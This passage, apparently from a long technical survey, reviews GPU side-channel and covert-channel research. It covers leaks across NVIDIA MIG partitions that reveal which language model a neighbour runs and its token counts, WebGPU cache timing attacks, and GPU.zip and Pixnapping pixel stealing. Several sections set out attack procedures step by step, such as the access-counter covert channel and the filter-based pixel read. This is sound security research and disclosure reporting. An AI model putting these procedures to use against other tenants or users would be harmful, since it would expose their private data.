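The length attack also requires the victim to process one request at a time (a batch size of one). If the victim processes eight requests together, they may finish at eight different moments, and the launch pattern changes each time one finishes. The spy might then learn the eight lengths, but not which request each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent a slice of a GPU mostly have light workloads, for which a batch size of one is common. That is plausible for a personal assistant, but a small company with several users could easily have a few requests running at once, even on a single instance.

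Workloads other than language models can also be victims. When the victim searched one of five known social networks, the spy identified which one with an F1 score of 98.4 percent, because a network's size and structure affect how many kernels the search launches and how long each one runs.

### Why the side channel fails on Ampere

The attack also worked on the H200, another Hopper GPU. On the A100 and A30, which have the first version of MIG, barriers in one instance still delayed reads in another, but launching a kernel didn't trigger any barriers. Two cooperating programs could still communicate because the sender could issue barriers deliberately, but a spy could detect almost nothing from an ordinary neural network.

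In this respect, the newer MIG leaks more than the older one. A victim on Ampere could still leak information if it constantly copied data between the CPU and GPU, because those copies do trigger barriers. A model might do this if it doesn't fit into its instance's memory.

Gu and colleagues tested several versions of CUDA and several NVIDIA drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025. None of them changed the result on either GPU generation. This suggests that the cause is in the hardware, or at least that routine updates hadn't changed it. The tests don't show whether NVIDIA could change its software so that a kernel launch on Hopper uses fewer wide barriers.

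### The page counters on Grace Hopper

*Behind Bars* covers the L2 cache, which NVIDIA says MIG divides, while *PAGE404* covers parts of Grace Hopper that MIG does not divide. Grace Hopper finds frequently used pages by counting how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory. When a region's count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the page being accessed to GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 of these access counters, in eight sets of 32. Each covers 2 MB of physical memory, although the driver moves memory in 64 KB pages. When a set is full, a new region of memory takes over the counter of an old one, much as new data replaces old data in a cache.

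The researchers tested whether MIG divides the counters by having a program in one instance read a page 254 times, two short of the limit. A program in another instance then read many pages of its own, after which the first program made its last two reads. If the page's counter had survived, the page should have moved to GPU memory, but it usually stayed where it was once the second program had used more than about 360 pages. The result was the same with MIG switched off, so the partition had made no difference.

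Two programs can send a bit through the counters as follows:

1. The receiver reads one of its pages almost 256 times and then pauses.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages of its own to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the remaining reads. If the page moves, the counter was still there and the bit is 0. If the page stays, the bit is 1.
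4. The receiver switches to a new page, because a page that has moved to the GPU no longer needs a counter.

The programs can't read physical addresses, so they can't determine which set a page belongs to. The researchers therefore requested memory in blocks of 512 MB. Each block contains 256 stretches of 2 MB, which match up with all 256 counters. The channel reached 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 percent. Using two sets raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5 percent.

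The counters also worked as a side channel under favourable conditions. A spy identified which of ten benchmark programs a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94.5 percent, but the researchers had first modified those programs to use system memory instead of GPU memory. A model that keeps all its data on the GPU would barely change these counters.

### A driver that serves every container

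The attacks on language models in *PAGE404* use a second leak, in the driver. After a counter reaches its limit, the driver handles an interrupt, works out which page to move, obtains several locks and starts the copy. It also deals with requests from other tenants, so the spy's page may have to wait. The spy measures the wait by counting how many times it can read the page before the page moves, normally 20 to 30. The count rises when a victim starts a program, launches kernels or allocates memory.

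As a covert channel, the attack reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4 percent error rate, but only about half of all runs transmitted the message successfully. It worked better as a side channel. With 100 traces for each of 20 language models, the best of five classifiers identified the model with an F1 score of 93.7 percent. Another classifier, which identified which of 25 sample GPU programs was running, scored 93.6 percent.

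The researchers also tested whether an attacker could learn models' fingerprints on one machine and use them to identify models on another, which Gu and colleagues did not test. They trained a classifier on a Grace Hopper machine at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one from the cloud provider Lambda with a different driver and CUDA version. The classifier identified the right model 72 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the model itself.

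Even to reach 72 percent, the researchers had to adjust the measurements to each machine's own average, so an attacker would need multiple recordings from the target machine. The classifier also relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which an attacker would rarely be able to record if a company loads its model once and runs it for weeks.

The token-count attack raises a similar doubt. The victim ran Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 20 prompts. The spy looked for the pattern that appears when the model's work ends and used its timing to estimate the number of tokens, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The traces also contain the start-up of a GPU program, so the victim apparently started a new program for each prompt. A permanent service wouldn't restart for each request, so the spy would have to find another sign that an answer was complete.

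The estimate includes tokens from both the prompt and the answer, although Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe it as the length of the prompt. The prompts had between 8 and 18 tokens and the answers between 9 and 128, so the attack mostly measured the answer. The model generated only about three tokens per second for the longest answers, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to well over a second.

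| | *Behind Bars* | *PAGE404* |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | H100 | Grace Hopper |
| What the spy measures | Delays in its own memory reads | Delays in moving its own pages |
| Covert channel | 1.57 kb/s after correction for errors | 8.1 kb/s with 4% errors |
| Which of 20 language models | F1 94.28% | F1 93.7%; 72% accuracy on another provider's machine |
| Number of tokens | Exact length of the answer in 97.4% of cases | Prompt and answer together, with an average error of 4.6 tokens |

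The attack on tenants who use only the CPU reached an F1 score of up to 89 percent for 25 benchmarks. The researchers attribute this result to delays caused by the memory-map lock. But they say these delays arise when threads of the same program change its memory, and the spy and the victim were separate programs. Something else, such as competition for the CPU, may explain at least part of the effect.

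### Would separate virtual machines help?

The tenants in *PAGE404* used containers, so they shared the host's driver. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* is a stricter arrangement that gives each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver and its own instance, and NVIDIA promises exclusive access to that instance's resources. Grace Hopper customers don't have this option because NVIDIA doesn't support vGPU software on computers with Arm processors.

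Even where separate drivers are available, they may not be enough to keep tenants apart. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that all these drivers depend on a single vGPU manager on the host, where similar delays could arise, though they had not tested this.

*MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, suggests that the concern is justified. It describes side channels between MIG instances through contention over page faults, which occur when a GPU program uses memory that isn't currently available to it. The GPU records the fault in a buffer and interrupts the host, and the driver then makes the memory available. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, the leak in *MIGraine* persists even when the instances belong to separate vGPUs. Page faults involve both hardware and software, so this persistence alone doesn't show where the contention occurs.

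This distinction affects which leaks can be fixed on existing hardware. An operator can give tenants separate drivers, and NVIDIA can rewrite a driver, but neither can add hardware partitions to a chip that is already in a server.

| Leak | What tenants share | Part of the memory system that MIG divides? | Likely effect of separate virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory barriers | Barrier operations in every part of the L2 cache | Yes | Little, because the effect is in the hardware |
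| Access counters | One pool of 256 counters | No | Little, for the same reason |
| Delays in moving pages | The driver on the host | No, this is software | Some, but the vGPU manager may leak too |
| Page faults | Hardware or software that handles faults | Unclear | Not enough to stop the leak |

Of these, the memory barriers are the most direct problem for NVIDIA's claim, because their leak crosses between MIG instances even though MIG divides the L2 cache. The access counters are more like the TLB on Ampere, which MIG did not divide. The driver leak would exist however well NVIDIA divided the chip.

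### What NVIDIA and AMD replied

Gu and colleagues reported their attack to NVIDIA on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report, asked them to keep it secret for three months, and lifted that restriction on October 13. It gave them no details of any plan to protect Hopper GPUs, but said that Blackwell has stronger MIG isolation, which weakens the signal relative to the noise.

A weaker signal makes an attack slower or less accurate, but a spy can sometimes compensate by averaging more measurements. If a model runs all day with the same launch pattern, the spy can measure that pattern many times. The exact length of one answer should be harder to recover, since the victim produces that answer only once.

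NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but said it didn't consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that contention in the driver is enough for their attack, so tenants don't need to share a physical NVLink connection.

They are right that the spy measures delays in the driver or the loss of a counter, rather than traffic on a link. NVIDIA may have meant more broadly that customers who don't trust each other shouldn't share a Grace Hopper module at all. The disagreement would then be about who should use MIG on these machines. But NVIDIA describes MIG instances as "fully isolated" without suggesting any such restriction.

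NVIDIA's other argument is stronger, because the attacks reveal which known model is running and roughly how much text it processes, but not the text itself. The reviewers who accepted *PAGE404* made a similar point, writing that recovering a model's input or output would have made the paper more convincing. Nazaraliyev and colleagues outline a finer-grained attack, in which the spy has a page in the same 2 MB stretch of memory as the victim's. Both then use the same counter, and the spy could estimate, to within 5 percent, how often the victim accessed that stretch. They present this mainly as a direction for future work.

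No independent test of these leaks on a Blackwell GPU seems to have appeared, so the evidence for better isolation there is NVIDIA's short remark. AMD's MI300X has a feature like MIG, called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX), but Gu and colleagues had no access to the hardware and sent AMD their findings instead. AMD investigated the attack on its own GPUs and said it would publish a security brief advising customers to keep following established practices against side channels. That reply does not establish whether one CPX partition can detect another's kernel launches.

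## Can a web page spy through the GPU by running its own programs?

In the attacks described so far, the spy was a program that somebody had installed or launched on the victim's computer or server. A web page gets onto a computer more easily, because people often open pages from strangers. WebGL gave pages none of the signals that the 2018 attacks needed, but its successor, WebGPU, lets a page run general programs on the visitor's GPU. In 2024, two teams used WebGPU to spy through GPU caches.

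### From drawing to computing

Browsers have supported WebGL since 2011. It lets a page send drawing commands along with shaders, small programs that the GPU runs for each corner of a shape or each pixel. The result is normally a picture. The page has little control over which threads run together, and the threads can't exchange values while they run.

WebGPU adds compute shaders, which are kernels that a page can launch. The page chooses how many threads to run, how to group them, and which parts of its own memory they read and in what order. Threads in a group can use shared memory, and atomic operations let many threads safely update the same number. A spy can therefore have some threads fill a cache while others keep time.

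An attacker limited to drawing commands can do little more than submit a drawing and time it, but even that can leak information. *WebGPU-SPY* (Ferguson, Wilson and Naghibijouybari, 2024) reports that Cronin and colleagues (2021) used WebGL on ARM chips to identify websites with up to 90.3 percent accuracy.

### What browsers restrict

A page never sends commands to the GPU directly. Its commands pass from the page's sandboxed process through a separate, more privileged GPU process to the driver, as Samdaliri, Yao and Jayarajah (2026) describe in *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation*. The browser rejects code that tries to read outside the page's own memory or to use uninitialised memory. Pages also have no access to hardware performance counters.

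Timers have caused more problems. CERT/CC, a US centre that tracks software vulnerabilities, reports that Chrome and Firefox disabled their high-precision timers after GLitch, a 2018 attack that used WebGL's timer to help corrupt a phone's memory. WebGPU's shader language has no clock. A separate feature, the timestamp query, can report how long a GPU task took, but the specification makes it optional because of timing attacks.

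Beaufort (2023), in *Intent to Ship*, announced in October that Google planned to offer timestamp queries only to isolated pages, which cut themselves off from other sites' content. The times would be rounded to 100 microseconds. Other Chromium developers worried that browsers would end up with different rules. In November, the standards group decided to allow the queries on all pages, always with the same rounding. According to Chrome for Developers' *Support WebGPU on Android*, Chrome still rounds to 100 microseconds, though developers can turn this off in their own browsers.

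A GPU normally reads from its cache or main memory in under a microsecond, so a clock with steps of 100 microseconds is too coarse to distinguish a single cache hit from a miss. But small delays add up over many reads, and Ferguson and colleagues point out that earlier attackers had identified websites with a coarse JavaScript clock by timing reads across the CPU's whole last-level cache. Both WebGPU teams built their own clocks.

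### Counting instead of a clock

In *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser*, Giner, Czerny and colleagues used one thread as a clock by having it constantly increment a number in memory. A second thread times a read from an address by recording the number before and after.

On an RTX 3080, 98 percent of L2 cache hits took no more than 95 counts, and 95 percent of misses took at least 119. If the counter goes from 1,000 to 1,080 during a read, the data was almost certainly in the cache. If it goes to 1,140 instead, the data probably came from main memory.

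Two details of GPU design complicate this. Threads in the same group of 32 may have to take turns when they run different instructions, which would stop the clock during the read. Giner and colleagues therefore put each thread in its own workgroup. The second thread might also see an outdated count in its own SM's L1 cache. Atomic operations solve this because they go straight to the shared L2 cache.

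This clock doesn't need a workgroup's shared memory, so removing that memory from WebGPU wouldn't stop it. Removing atomic operations would stop the clock, but ordinary programs need them too.

### Keystrokes, an encryption key and a hidden message

Giner and colleagues tested the clock on 11 desktop and laptop GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD, and then used it in three attacks.

The first attack recorded when a user typed. Like the 2018 keystroke attack, it relied on the browser redrawing the text box, which in this case pushed other data out of the L2 cache. The spy page filled about a third of the cache with its own data and kept checking how much of that data remained. When more than half was gone, the page recorded an event. It then discarded events that followed each other too closely or matched the cursor's regular blinking.

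On eight NVIDIA GPUs, the F1 score was between 82 and 98 percent. In a test with 100 keystrokes, the spy found 98 on an RTX 3060 Mobile with one false alarm, and 99 on a GTX 1650 with 42 false alarms. The attack was impractical on the RTX 4090 because checking enough of its 72 MB cache took more than 200 milliseconds each time. A script generated the keystrokes at intervals modelled on human typing, and nothing else on the screen was changing. A video or an animated advertisement would cause many more redraws. The researchers recovered the timing of the keystrokes but no passwords.

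The second attack recovered a complete AES key from an encryption program on the same GPU. The program's lookup tables filled 32 lines of the cache. The spy first had the program encrypt chosen texts, and compared the results to learn which of its own cache entries each table line pushed out. It then watched the victim's encryptions. If an encryption hadn't used a certain table line, the spy used that fact and the encrypted output to rule out some values for parts of the key. Once fewer than about a trillion keys were left, it tried them all.

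This took about six minutes on both an RTX 3060 Mobile and an RTX 3060 Ti, and worked in all 50 runs on each. But the attacker must be able to request encryptions from the victim's program and see its encrypted output. A file server that encrypts on its GPU might allow this, but someone would also have to be browsing the web on that server.

The third experiment was a covert channel from an ordinary CUDA program to a web page, which can pass on what it receives over the internet. The sender grouped 1,024 cache sets into pairs and sent each bit by disturbing one of the two sets in a pair. The 512 pairs carried 64 bytes every 5 milliseconds, or 12.8 kilobytes per second. On the RTX 3080, 2.2 percent of the bits were wrong, which reduced the capacity to 10.9 kilobytes (about 87 kilobits) per second. Shortening the interval to 4 milliseconds raised the error rate to 15.9 percent and cut the capacity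 to about 6 kilobytes per second.

The receiver must find the cache sets before any of this can start. Finding them took nearly three minutes on the RTX 3080 and up to about 14 minutes on older cards, and the visitor has to keep the page open for that long.

The attacks mostly failed on AMD's cards. Cache hits and misses differed by only two timer counts, and on the RX 6800 XT the keystroke attack produced 533 false positives for 99 real keystrokes. The search for cache sets failed on both AMD cards. Giner and colleagues had only brief remote access to the cards and believe the attacks could be made to work.

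### Recognising websites on Intel laptops

Ferguson and colleagues attacked the GPUs built into Intel's processors. One thread repeatedly read a buffer as large as the GPU's L3 cache, while 64 other threads timed it by incrementing a counter in the workgroup's shared memory. When the browser draws a page in another tab, it pushes part of the buffer out of the cache, so the next read of the buffer takes longer.

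The attack uses the L3 cache because it is the first cache level that drawing and computing share on these GPUs. Programs on the CPU don't use it, so they add little noise. The spy can't tell which cache sets the browser used, but it doesn't have to search for colliding addresses.

At first, the spy's shader ran continuously, which slowed the browser enough that a user would have noticed. The researchers replaced it with hundreds of very short shaders, which took 50 measurements per second. Spreading the reads over more threads raised the rate to as many as 170. Eight threads per subslice (Intel's counterpart of an SM) worked best, because additional threads interfered with one another.

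The table shows the best F1 score on each laptop for recognising 100 popular websites.

| Intel GPU generation | One reading thread | Eight threads on one subslice | Eight threads on every subslice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen9 | 71.9% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Gen9.5 | 71.0% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| Gen11 | 72.8% | 81.8% | 90.4% |

These scores are close to those of native programs, even though the spy ran in a browser tab. It could recognise a site but not read its contents, which requires a different leak that comes from how GPUs compress images. When the classifier was trained on full-screen windows, its accuracy on the Gen11 laptop dropped to 84 percent for windows at 70 percent of the screen's width and 78 percent at half width.

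The researchers also added 5,000 other websites, which the classifier had to label as not on its list. F1 on the Gen11 laptop was still 89.8 percent. But these sites made up only a third of the visits in the test. Most people spend far more of their time on sites outside any such list, so in real use a larger share of the spy's matches would be false.

### Shaders that the browser has compiled before

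A page may also be able to learn about browsing that happened before it opened. Browsers have to compile a shader before the GPU can run it, and they or the driver may keep the result. If the same shader compiles unusually fast, some page has probably used it already. If only one website uses that shader, the page could infer an earlier visit to that website.

*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) measured this effect. On a Windows computer with an AMD GPU, a page could tell new shaders from previously compiled ones with an AUC of 0.986. The AUC was 0.948 when a page from a different site had compiled the shader, and 0.958 across two Chrome profiles. Oddly, it was only 0.545, close to guessing, between two tabs of the same site. These comparisons changed several conditions at once, so they don't show which part of the system keeps the compiled shaders. The study also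 used artificial shaders and didn't try to identify visits to real websites.

Less precise clocks reduce this leak, but not all others. On an Apple M1, the average AUC between different browsers fell from 0.718 to 0.512 when the page could only time whole screen frames. A page with the same coarse timing could still detect whether a native program was using the GPU, with an F1 score of 0.946.

### Identifying the device

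A page can also measure the GPU to recognise the visitor's computer, without spying on another program. This is called device fingerprinting, and advertisers could use it to track people who delete their cookies. DrawnApart, a technique by Laor and colleagues, uses WebGL to have the GPU draw a series of shapes, and measures the speed of each execution unit as the fingerprint.

A good fingerprint has to be unique and stable. Santos-Grueiro collected 1,095 results from volunteers' browsers, and the combination of WebGPU outputs and timings was different in every one. But of 80 browsers that ran the test more than once, only 57 produced the same combination each time. WebGPU added little to existing methods, because ordinary features such as fonts, screen size and WebGL details already made 1,091 of the 1,095 results unique.

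### What websites do with WebGPU

Santos-Grueiro also visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an automated browser to see how they use WebGPU. Of the 7,477 pages that loaded, 56 contained WebGPU code or called the API. Most of the calls only checked whether the browser could offer a GPU. One page then requested access to the GPU, but none compiled a shader or ran anything on it while loading.

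In 28 of the 56 cases, the WebGPU code appeared near code that looked related to fingerprinting. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the sites track anyone, since a single script often bundles code for many purposes. Other sites used WebGPU to detect abuse or to check whether a video player would work.

The study therefore found no cache attack on a real website, but it could easily have missed one because the automated browser didn't click, log in or accept cookie notices. An attacker could wait for one of these actions before starting, or use a less popular site.

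### What browser makers have changed

Browser makers mainly rely on coarse clocks as a defense. Timestamp queries are now widely available, and Web3D Survey's *timestamp-query on Mac OS* lists them in about 97 percent of the Mac browsers it tested. Rounding their results to 100 microseconds makes simple timing attacks harder, but it doesn't affect a counter that the page builds itself. WebGPU's specification is still a draft, according to W3C's *GPU for the Web Working Group*, so the rules could change.

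Giner and colleagues asked browser makers to treat the GPU like a camera or microphone, which a page can use only with the user's permission. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Shows Risks of Browsers Giving Websites Access to GPU*, the Chromium team rejected the idea because, in its experience, asking people to make security decisions they don't understand adds friction without making them safer. That concern is reasonable because few users could judge why a news site needs their GPU. But a prompt would at least stop a page from using the GPU unnoticed, and very few pages in the 2026 crawl would have triggered one.

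AMD replied that the researchers had not demonstrated an exploit against its products. That is fair about the complete attacks, but the counter could distinguish hits from misses on both AMD cards. The researchers said that none of the other companies they had notified planned to do anything.

The shader leak may be easier to fix, because browsers could keep a separate store of compiled shaders for each site. Santos-Grueiro imitated this by slightly changing the shaders' source code so that the browser treated them as new. On Windows, this lowered the AUC from 0.994 to 0.606 and added about 6 milliseconds to each repeated compilation. The test was small, and a real fix would require changes inside the browser.

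## How does automatic data compression let a web page or app read pixels?

A web page can use ordinary visual effects, instead of WebGPU programs, to read what another site displays. This works because GPUs compress images automatically, and how well an image compresses depends on what it contains.

### Compression that software doesn't request

A GPU constantly moves image data to and from memory, and this traffic often limits its speed. Compression reduces the traffic. Developers can choose lossy formats, which shrink every image by the same ratio but lose some detail. A GPU can't safely use lossy compression on every image, because the errors would build up over many drawing steps. Automatic compression therefore has to be lossless, meaning the GPU can restore every pixel exactly, but it shrinks some images much more than others.

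*GPU.zip* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2024) lists seven GPU designers that have publicly described such compression, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple. The companies keep the algorithms secret, and the GPU compresses data without programs requesting it or being notified. The compression doesn't save memory, because the GPU still reserves the full space for each image, plus a little extra to mark which blocks it has compressed.

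The researchers worked out several of these algorithms. An older one from Intel handles 32 pixels at a time, which normally fill two 64-byte cache lines. The GPU finds the lowest value of each colour in the block and calculates how much each pixel differs from those values. If the differences fit into 14 bits per pixel, the GPU stores the compressed block in one cache line. Otherwise it stores the block unchanged.

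Suppose that in a block of blue sky, the red, green and blue values each vary by no more than 7. Each value's difference from the lowest in the block fits into 3 bits, so a pixel needs 9 bits and the block compresses. A block of random noise doesn't compress because its values range from 0 to 255, so each pixel needs 24 bits.

Suppose a secret pixel determines whether an image of 4 million pixels is all black or all noise. The GPU moves 16 MB each time it reads or writes the noise, but only 8 MB for the black image. If it does this 40 times to draw one frame (one complete picture on the screen), it moves 640 MB for noise and 320 MB for black. At 20 GB per second, that takes 32 milliseconds for noise and 16 for black, so anyone who can time the frame learns the colour of the secret pixel.

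In practice, the time per frame varies less than memory traffic because the GPU has other work to do. On an Intel desktop processor with a built-in GPU, a noise image caused twice as much memory traffic as a black one, but the time per frame only rose from 70.5 to 78.1 milliseconds. An AMD chip compressed black images far more. Its traffic rose from 9 MB per frame for black to 1,214 MB for noise, and the time per frame rose from 27.9 to 37.4 milliseconds.

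### From one pixel to a measurable delay

Browsers let one page embed another, for example to display a map or a video. The outer page can't read the inner page's text or pixels, but it can apply visual effects called SVG filters to them. In 2013, Paul Stone showed that some filters took longer on pixels of one colour than on pixels of another, which let the outer page read the inner one. Browser makers then rewrote the filters to do the same work for every colour.

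GPU.zip gets around that fix as follows:

1. A malicious page embeds a page that displays something private, such as the visitor's username.
2. It selects one pixel, turns it pure black or pure white, and enlarges it to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels.
3. It multiplies the enlarged pixel by random noise. Black stays black, while white turns into noise. The page repeats this in many layers to create more memory traffic.
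4. It measures how long the browser takes to draw each frame.
5. It compares the average with times for black and white pixels of its own, records the colour, and moves on to the next pixel.

The browser's coarse clock is good enough for this, because the page can average many frames.

Where the CPU and GPU share a cache, the page can measure cache use instead of drawing time. Like the WebGPU spy on Intel laptops, it checks how much of its own data the drawing has pushed out of the cache. An image of noise pushes out more than a compressed black image does. On the Intel desktop, reading the data took 6 milliseconds when all of it was still in the cache and 14 milliseconds when none of it was.

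A constant-time filter runs the same instructions whatever the colour of the pixel. This stops Stone's attack but not GPU.zip, because the GPU compresses the filter's output in hardware. The filter does as many multiplications for black as for noise, but the compressed black output takes fewer bytes to move, and rewriting the filter can't change that.

### Accuracy and speed

The researchers tested the attack in Chrome on a checkerboard of 48 by 48 pixels. Random guessing would get half of the pixels right.

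| GPU | Accuracy, drawing time | Seconds per pixel | Accuracy, cache use | Seconds per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel UHD 630 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 98.3% | 0.5 |
| Intel UHD 770 | 93.8% | 2 | 96.2% | 0.4 |
| Intel UHD 620 (Windows) | 98.3% | 1 | 94.3% | 2 |
| Intel UHD 620 (Linux) | 95.6% | 0.8 | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| AMD Radeon Vega 8 | 93.4% | 0.2 | 97.5% | 0.5 |
| NVIDIA RTX 2080 Super | 99.6% | 2 | Not reported | – |
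| NVIDIA RTX 3060 Laptop | 96.9% | 2 | Not reported | – |
| Apple M1 | 96.8% | 5 | Not reported | – |
| Arm Mali-G78 (Pixel 6 phone) | 68.6% | 5 | Not reported | – |

Reading the whole checkerboard took about six minutes on the AMD chip and more than three hours on the M1. An earlier attack in *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used changes in the GPU's power use and clock speed, and needed about 8 seconds per pixel on an M1 laptop.

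The evidence that compression causes the leak is strongest for the Intel and AMD GPUs, whose compression algorithms the researchers reverse-engineered. For the NVIDIA and Arm GPUs, they had only preliminary results showing that memory traffic changed with the pixel's colour.

In a more realistic test, the page stole a Wikipedia username while a YouTube video played in another window. It recovered 97 percent of the pixels correctly in 30 minutes on the AMD chip, and 98.3 percent in 215 minutes on the Intel desktop. The username was readable in both cases, but a visitor would have to keep the malicious page open throughout.

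### Why most sensitive sites were safe

According to the researchers' *GPU.zip* website, the attack needs a browser that does three things:

- It loads embedded pages with the user's cookies, so that the page appears as it does when the user is logged in.
- It lets the outer page apply SVG filters to the embedded page.
- It draws the result on the GPU.

Chrome met all three conditions in 2023, but Firefox and Safari did not. The victim's site also has to allow other sites to embed it. Wikipedia allowed embedding, but most sites with sensitive content, such as banks and email services, already refused it because it makes other attacks possible too.

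In September 2023, Google was still deciding whether to change Chrome. Browsers have since blocked the attack by restricting embedded pages (Goodin, 2025, *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones*), but the leak in the GPUs remains.

A program outside the browser can still use the compression to read pixels. Xu, Ding and Fei (2025), in *EXAM*, measured its effect on Apple's M1 through the cache that the CPU and GPU share. Their pixel-stealing attack works even if the drawing time is constant, and despite a security fix that Apple had released for related attacks. They also captured the screen without embedding a web page, although only in bands of 57 rows on a screen with 1,600.

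### A faster attack through the CPU

In *Pixel Thief* (2023), O'Connell, Aben Sour and colleagues also stole pixels with SVG filters, but they used a leak in the browser's code. When the CPU runs a filter that changes colours, it looks up each new colour in a table. The position in the table depends on the old colour, so a program that monitors the CPU's cache can work out which colours the filter processed.

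The spy needs a precise clock for this, which browsers don't give to a page that embeds ordinary sites. O'Connell and colleagues therefore used two pages in separate tabs. One embedded the victim's site, while the other had the clock and monitored the cache. A server passed messages between them. The visitor had to click once to let the attacker open the second tab.

Pixel Thief read 267 bits per second. Attacks that time whole frames can read at most one bit per frame, or 60 bits per second on a typical screen, and GPU.zip read about six at best. Pixel Thief is faster because the filter looks up many pixels during one frame, and the spy can record them in order. It could recover text from an embedded page, including a Wikipedia username, and find out which links the user had visited.

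However, it works only when the CPU runs the filter, and browsers normally use the GPU. The researchers found combinations of filters that made Firefox switch to the CPU. They found no such method for Chrome, so the attack on Chrome worked only on computers whose graphics hardware or drivers it didn't support. Stealing pixels from other sites in Firefox also required a version without Total Cookie Protection, which keeps embedded sites from using cookies from the user's normal visits.

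Browser makers could remove this leak by rewriting the filter so that the memory addresses it reads no longer depend on the colours, but this would not stop GPU.zip.

### Pixnapping

Browsers can stop pages from embedding each other, but phone apps need to open one another. For example, a shopping app may open a banking app to confirm a payment. Android apps do this by sending requests called intents. Wang, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) used intents in *Pixnapping* to bring GPU.zip's method to Android.

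The victim has to install and open a malicious app, but the app needs no special permissions. According to Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability*, the app sends an intent that makes another app draw a private screen, then immediately covers that screen with its own windows. One window is opaque except for a tiny hole over the target pixel. Another blurs what is underneath, spreading that pixel's colour over a larger area. The app can't read the combined image, but it can measure how long the phone takes to draw it, which depends on whether the pixel is white.

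On Google's Pixel phones, the researchers traced the timing difference to compression by counting the GPU's memory reads, and they ruled out changes in power and clock speed as the cause. They didn't repeat this analysis on the Samsung Galaxy S25, so the cause there is less certain.

The Pixnapping researchers stole data from Gmail, Google Maps, Signal, the payment app Venmo and several other services. The attack reads roughly 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil 'Pixnapping' Android Attack That Steals On‑Screen Data in Seconds*, so larger areas of the screen take a long time. The Gmail attack works only if the newest email stays at the top of the inbox for 10 to 25 hours, which makes it impractical against most people.

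The most serious target was Google Authenticator, which displays six-digit login codes that change every 30 seconds. To finish in time, the researchers took only 16 measurements per pixel, compared with 34 or 64 in their other attacks, and started at the moment a new code appeared. They tried to steal 100 codes on each Pixel phone. Goodin quotes the results:

| Phone | Complete codes recovered | Average time |
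|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 seconds |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 seconds |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 seconds |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 seconds |
| Galaxy S25 | Not possible within 30 seconds | – |

Even a 29 percent success rate is a serious risk, because an attacker who fails can try again with the next code. If attempts are independent, at least one of three on a Pixel 8 would succeed about 64 percent of the time. The attacker normally also needs the victim's password.

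The Pixel 6 did worst in the GPU.zip tests but best here. One likely reason is that an Android app can use much more precise timers than a web page.

Pixnapping can't steal a secret that an app stores but never displays. According to Kaspersky, Android's setting that blocks screenshots of sensitive windows doesn't stop the attack, because the malicious app never takes a screenshot.

### An uncertain patch

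The researchers told Google about the attack in February 2025. In September, Google released a patch aimed at apps that request a very large number of blurs. The researchers soon found a way around it by changing the attack's timing. The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who called the September patch partial and promised another in the December security bulletin. Google also said it had seen no evidence that criminals were using the attack.

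It is unclear whether Google released the second patch. Its December 2025 bulletin doesn't list the flaw (CVE-2025-48561), even in the version updated in March 2026. A personal blog post, *gpu.zip and pixnapping* (2026), describes the December update as a full fix but gives no evidence. Google may have released the patch without listing it there, since phone makers also publish their own bulletins. The researchers' attack code is now public, so an incomplete fix would matter more than it did in 2025.

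The researchers also reported that a malicious app can use the same technique to find out which other apps are on the phone, even though Android has restricted access to that list since version 11. Google decided not to fix this problem.

### Who should fix the leak?

The GPU.zip researchers told AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm about the leak in March 2023. Most declined to act. One replied that the leak was outside its threat model, and another that software was responsible for preventing it. None had committed to a patch by September 2023, and Kaspersky reported two years later that no maker of phone GPUs had announced one.

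The second reply is hard to defend, because software can't easily control compression that it doesn't know about. Browser makers stopped the web attack without help from the GPU makers by closing one route to the leak, but Pixnapping then used another through Android. The risk was also known before GPU.zip. *Safecracker* (2020), a paper on NVIDIA's research site, had warned that compressed caches are insecure because merely storing data in them reveals something about it.

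Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues want GPU makers to let programs mark sensitive images to be left uncompressed, rather than turn compression off everywhere. Intel's GPUs already skip compression for images stored in a certain layout, but a program that relied on this could lose its protection with the next GPU or update.

For Android, the Pixnapping researchers suggest letting sensitive apps opt out of appearing underneath another app's windows, and limiting how precisely apps can measure drawing times. Google would have to make both changes. InfoQ (2025) reports that app developers appear to have no way to protect their apps.

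## How well would the reported attacks work outside the laboratory?

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the victim, put the spy next to it and knew roughly what it would run. A real attacker has to find the victim first, and may not know what other programs are on the GPU.

### Getting next to the victim

*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) divides a cloud attack into four steps. The attacker studies how the cloud assigns jobs to servers, launches jobs in a way that exploits this, checks whether any of them is on the victim's server, and then starts spying. Most side-channel research covers only the last step.

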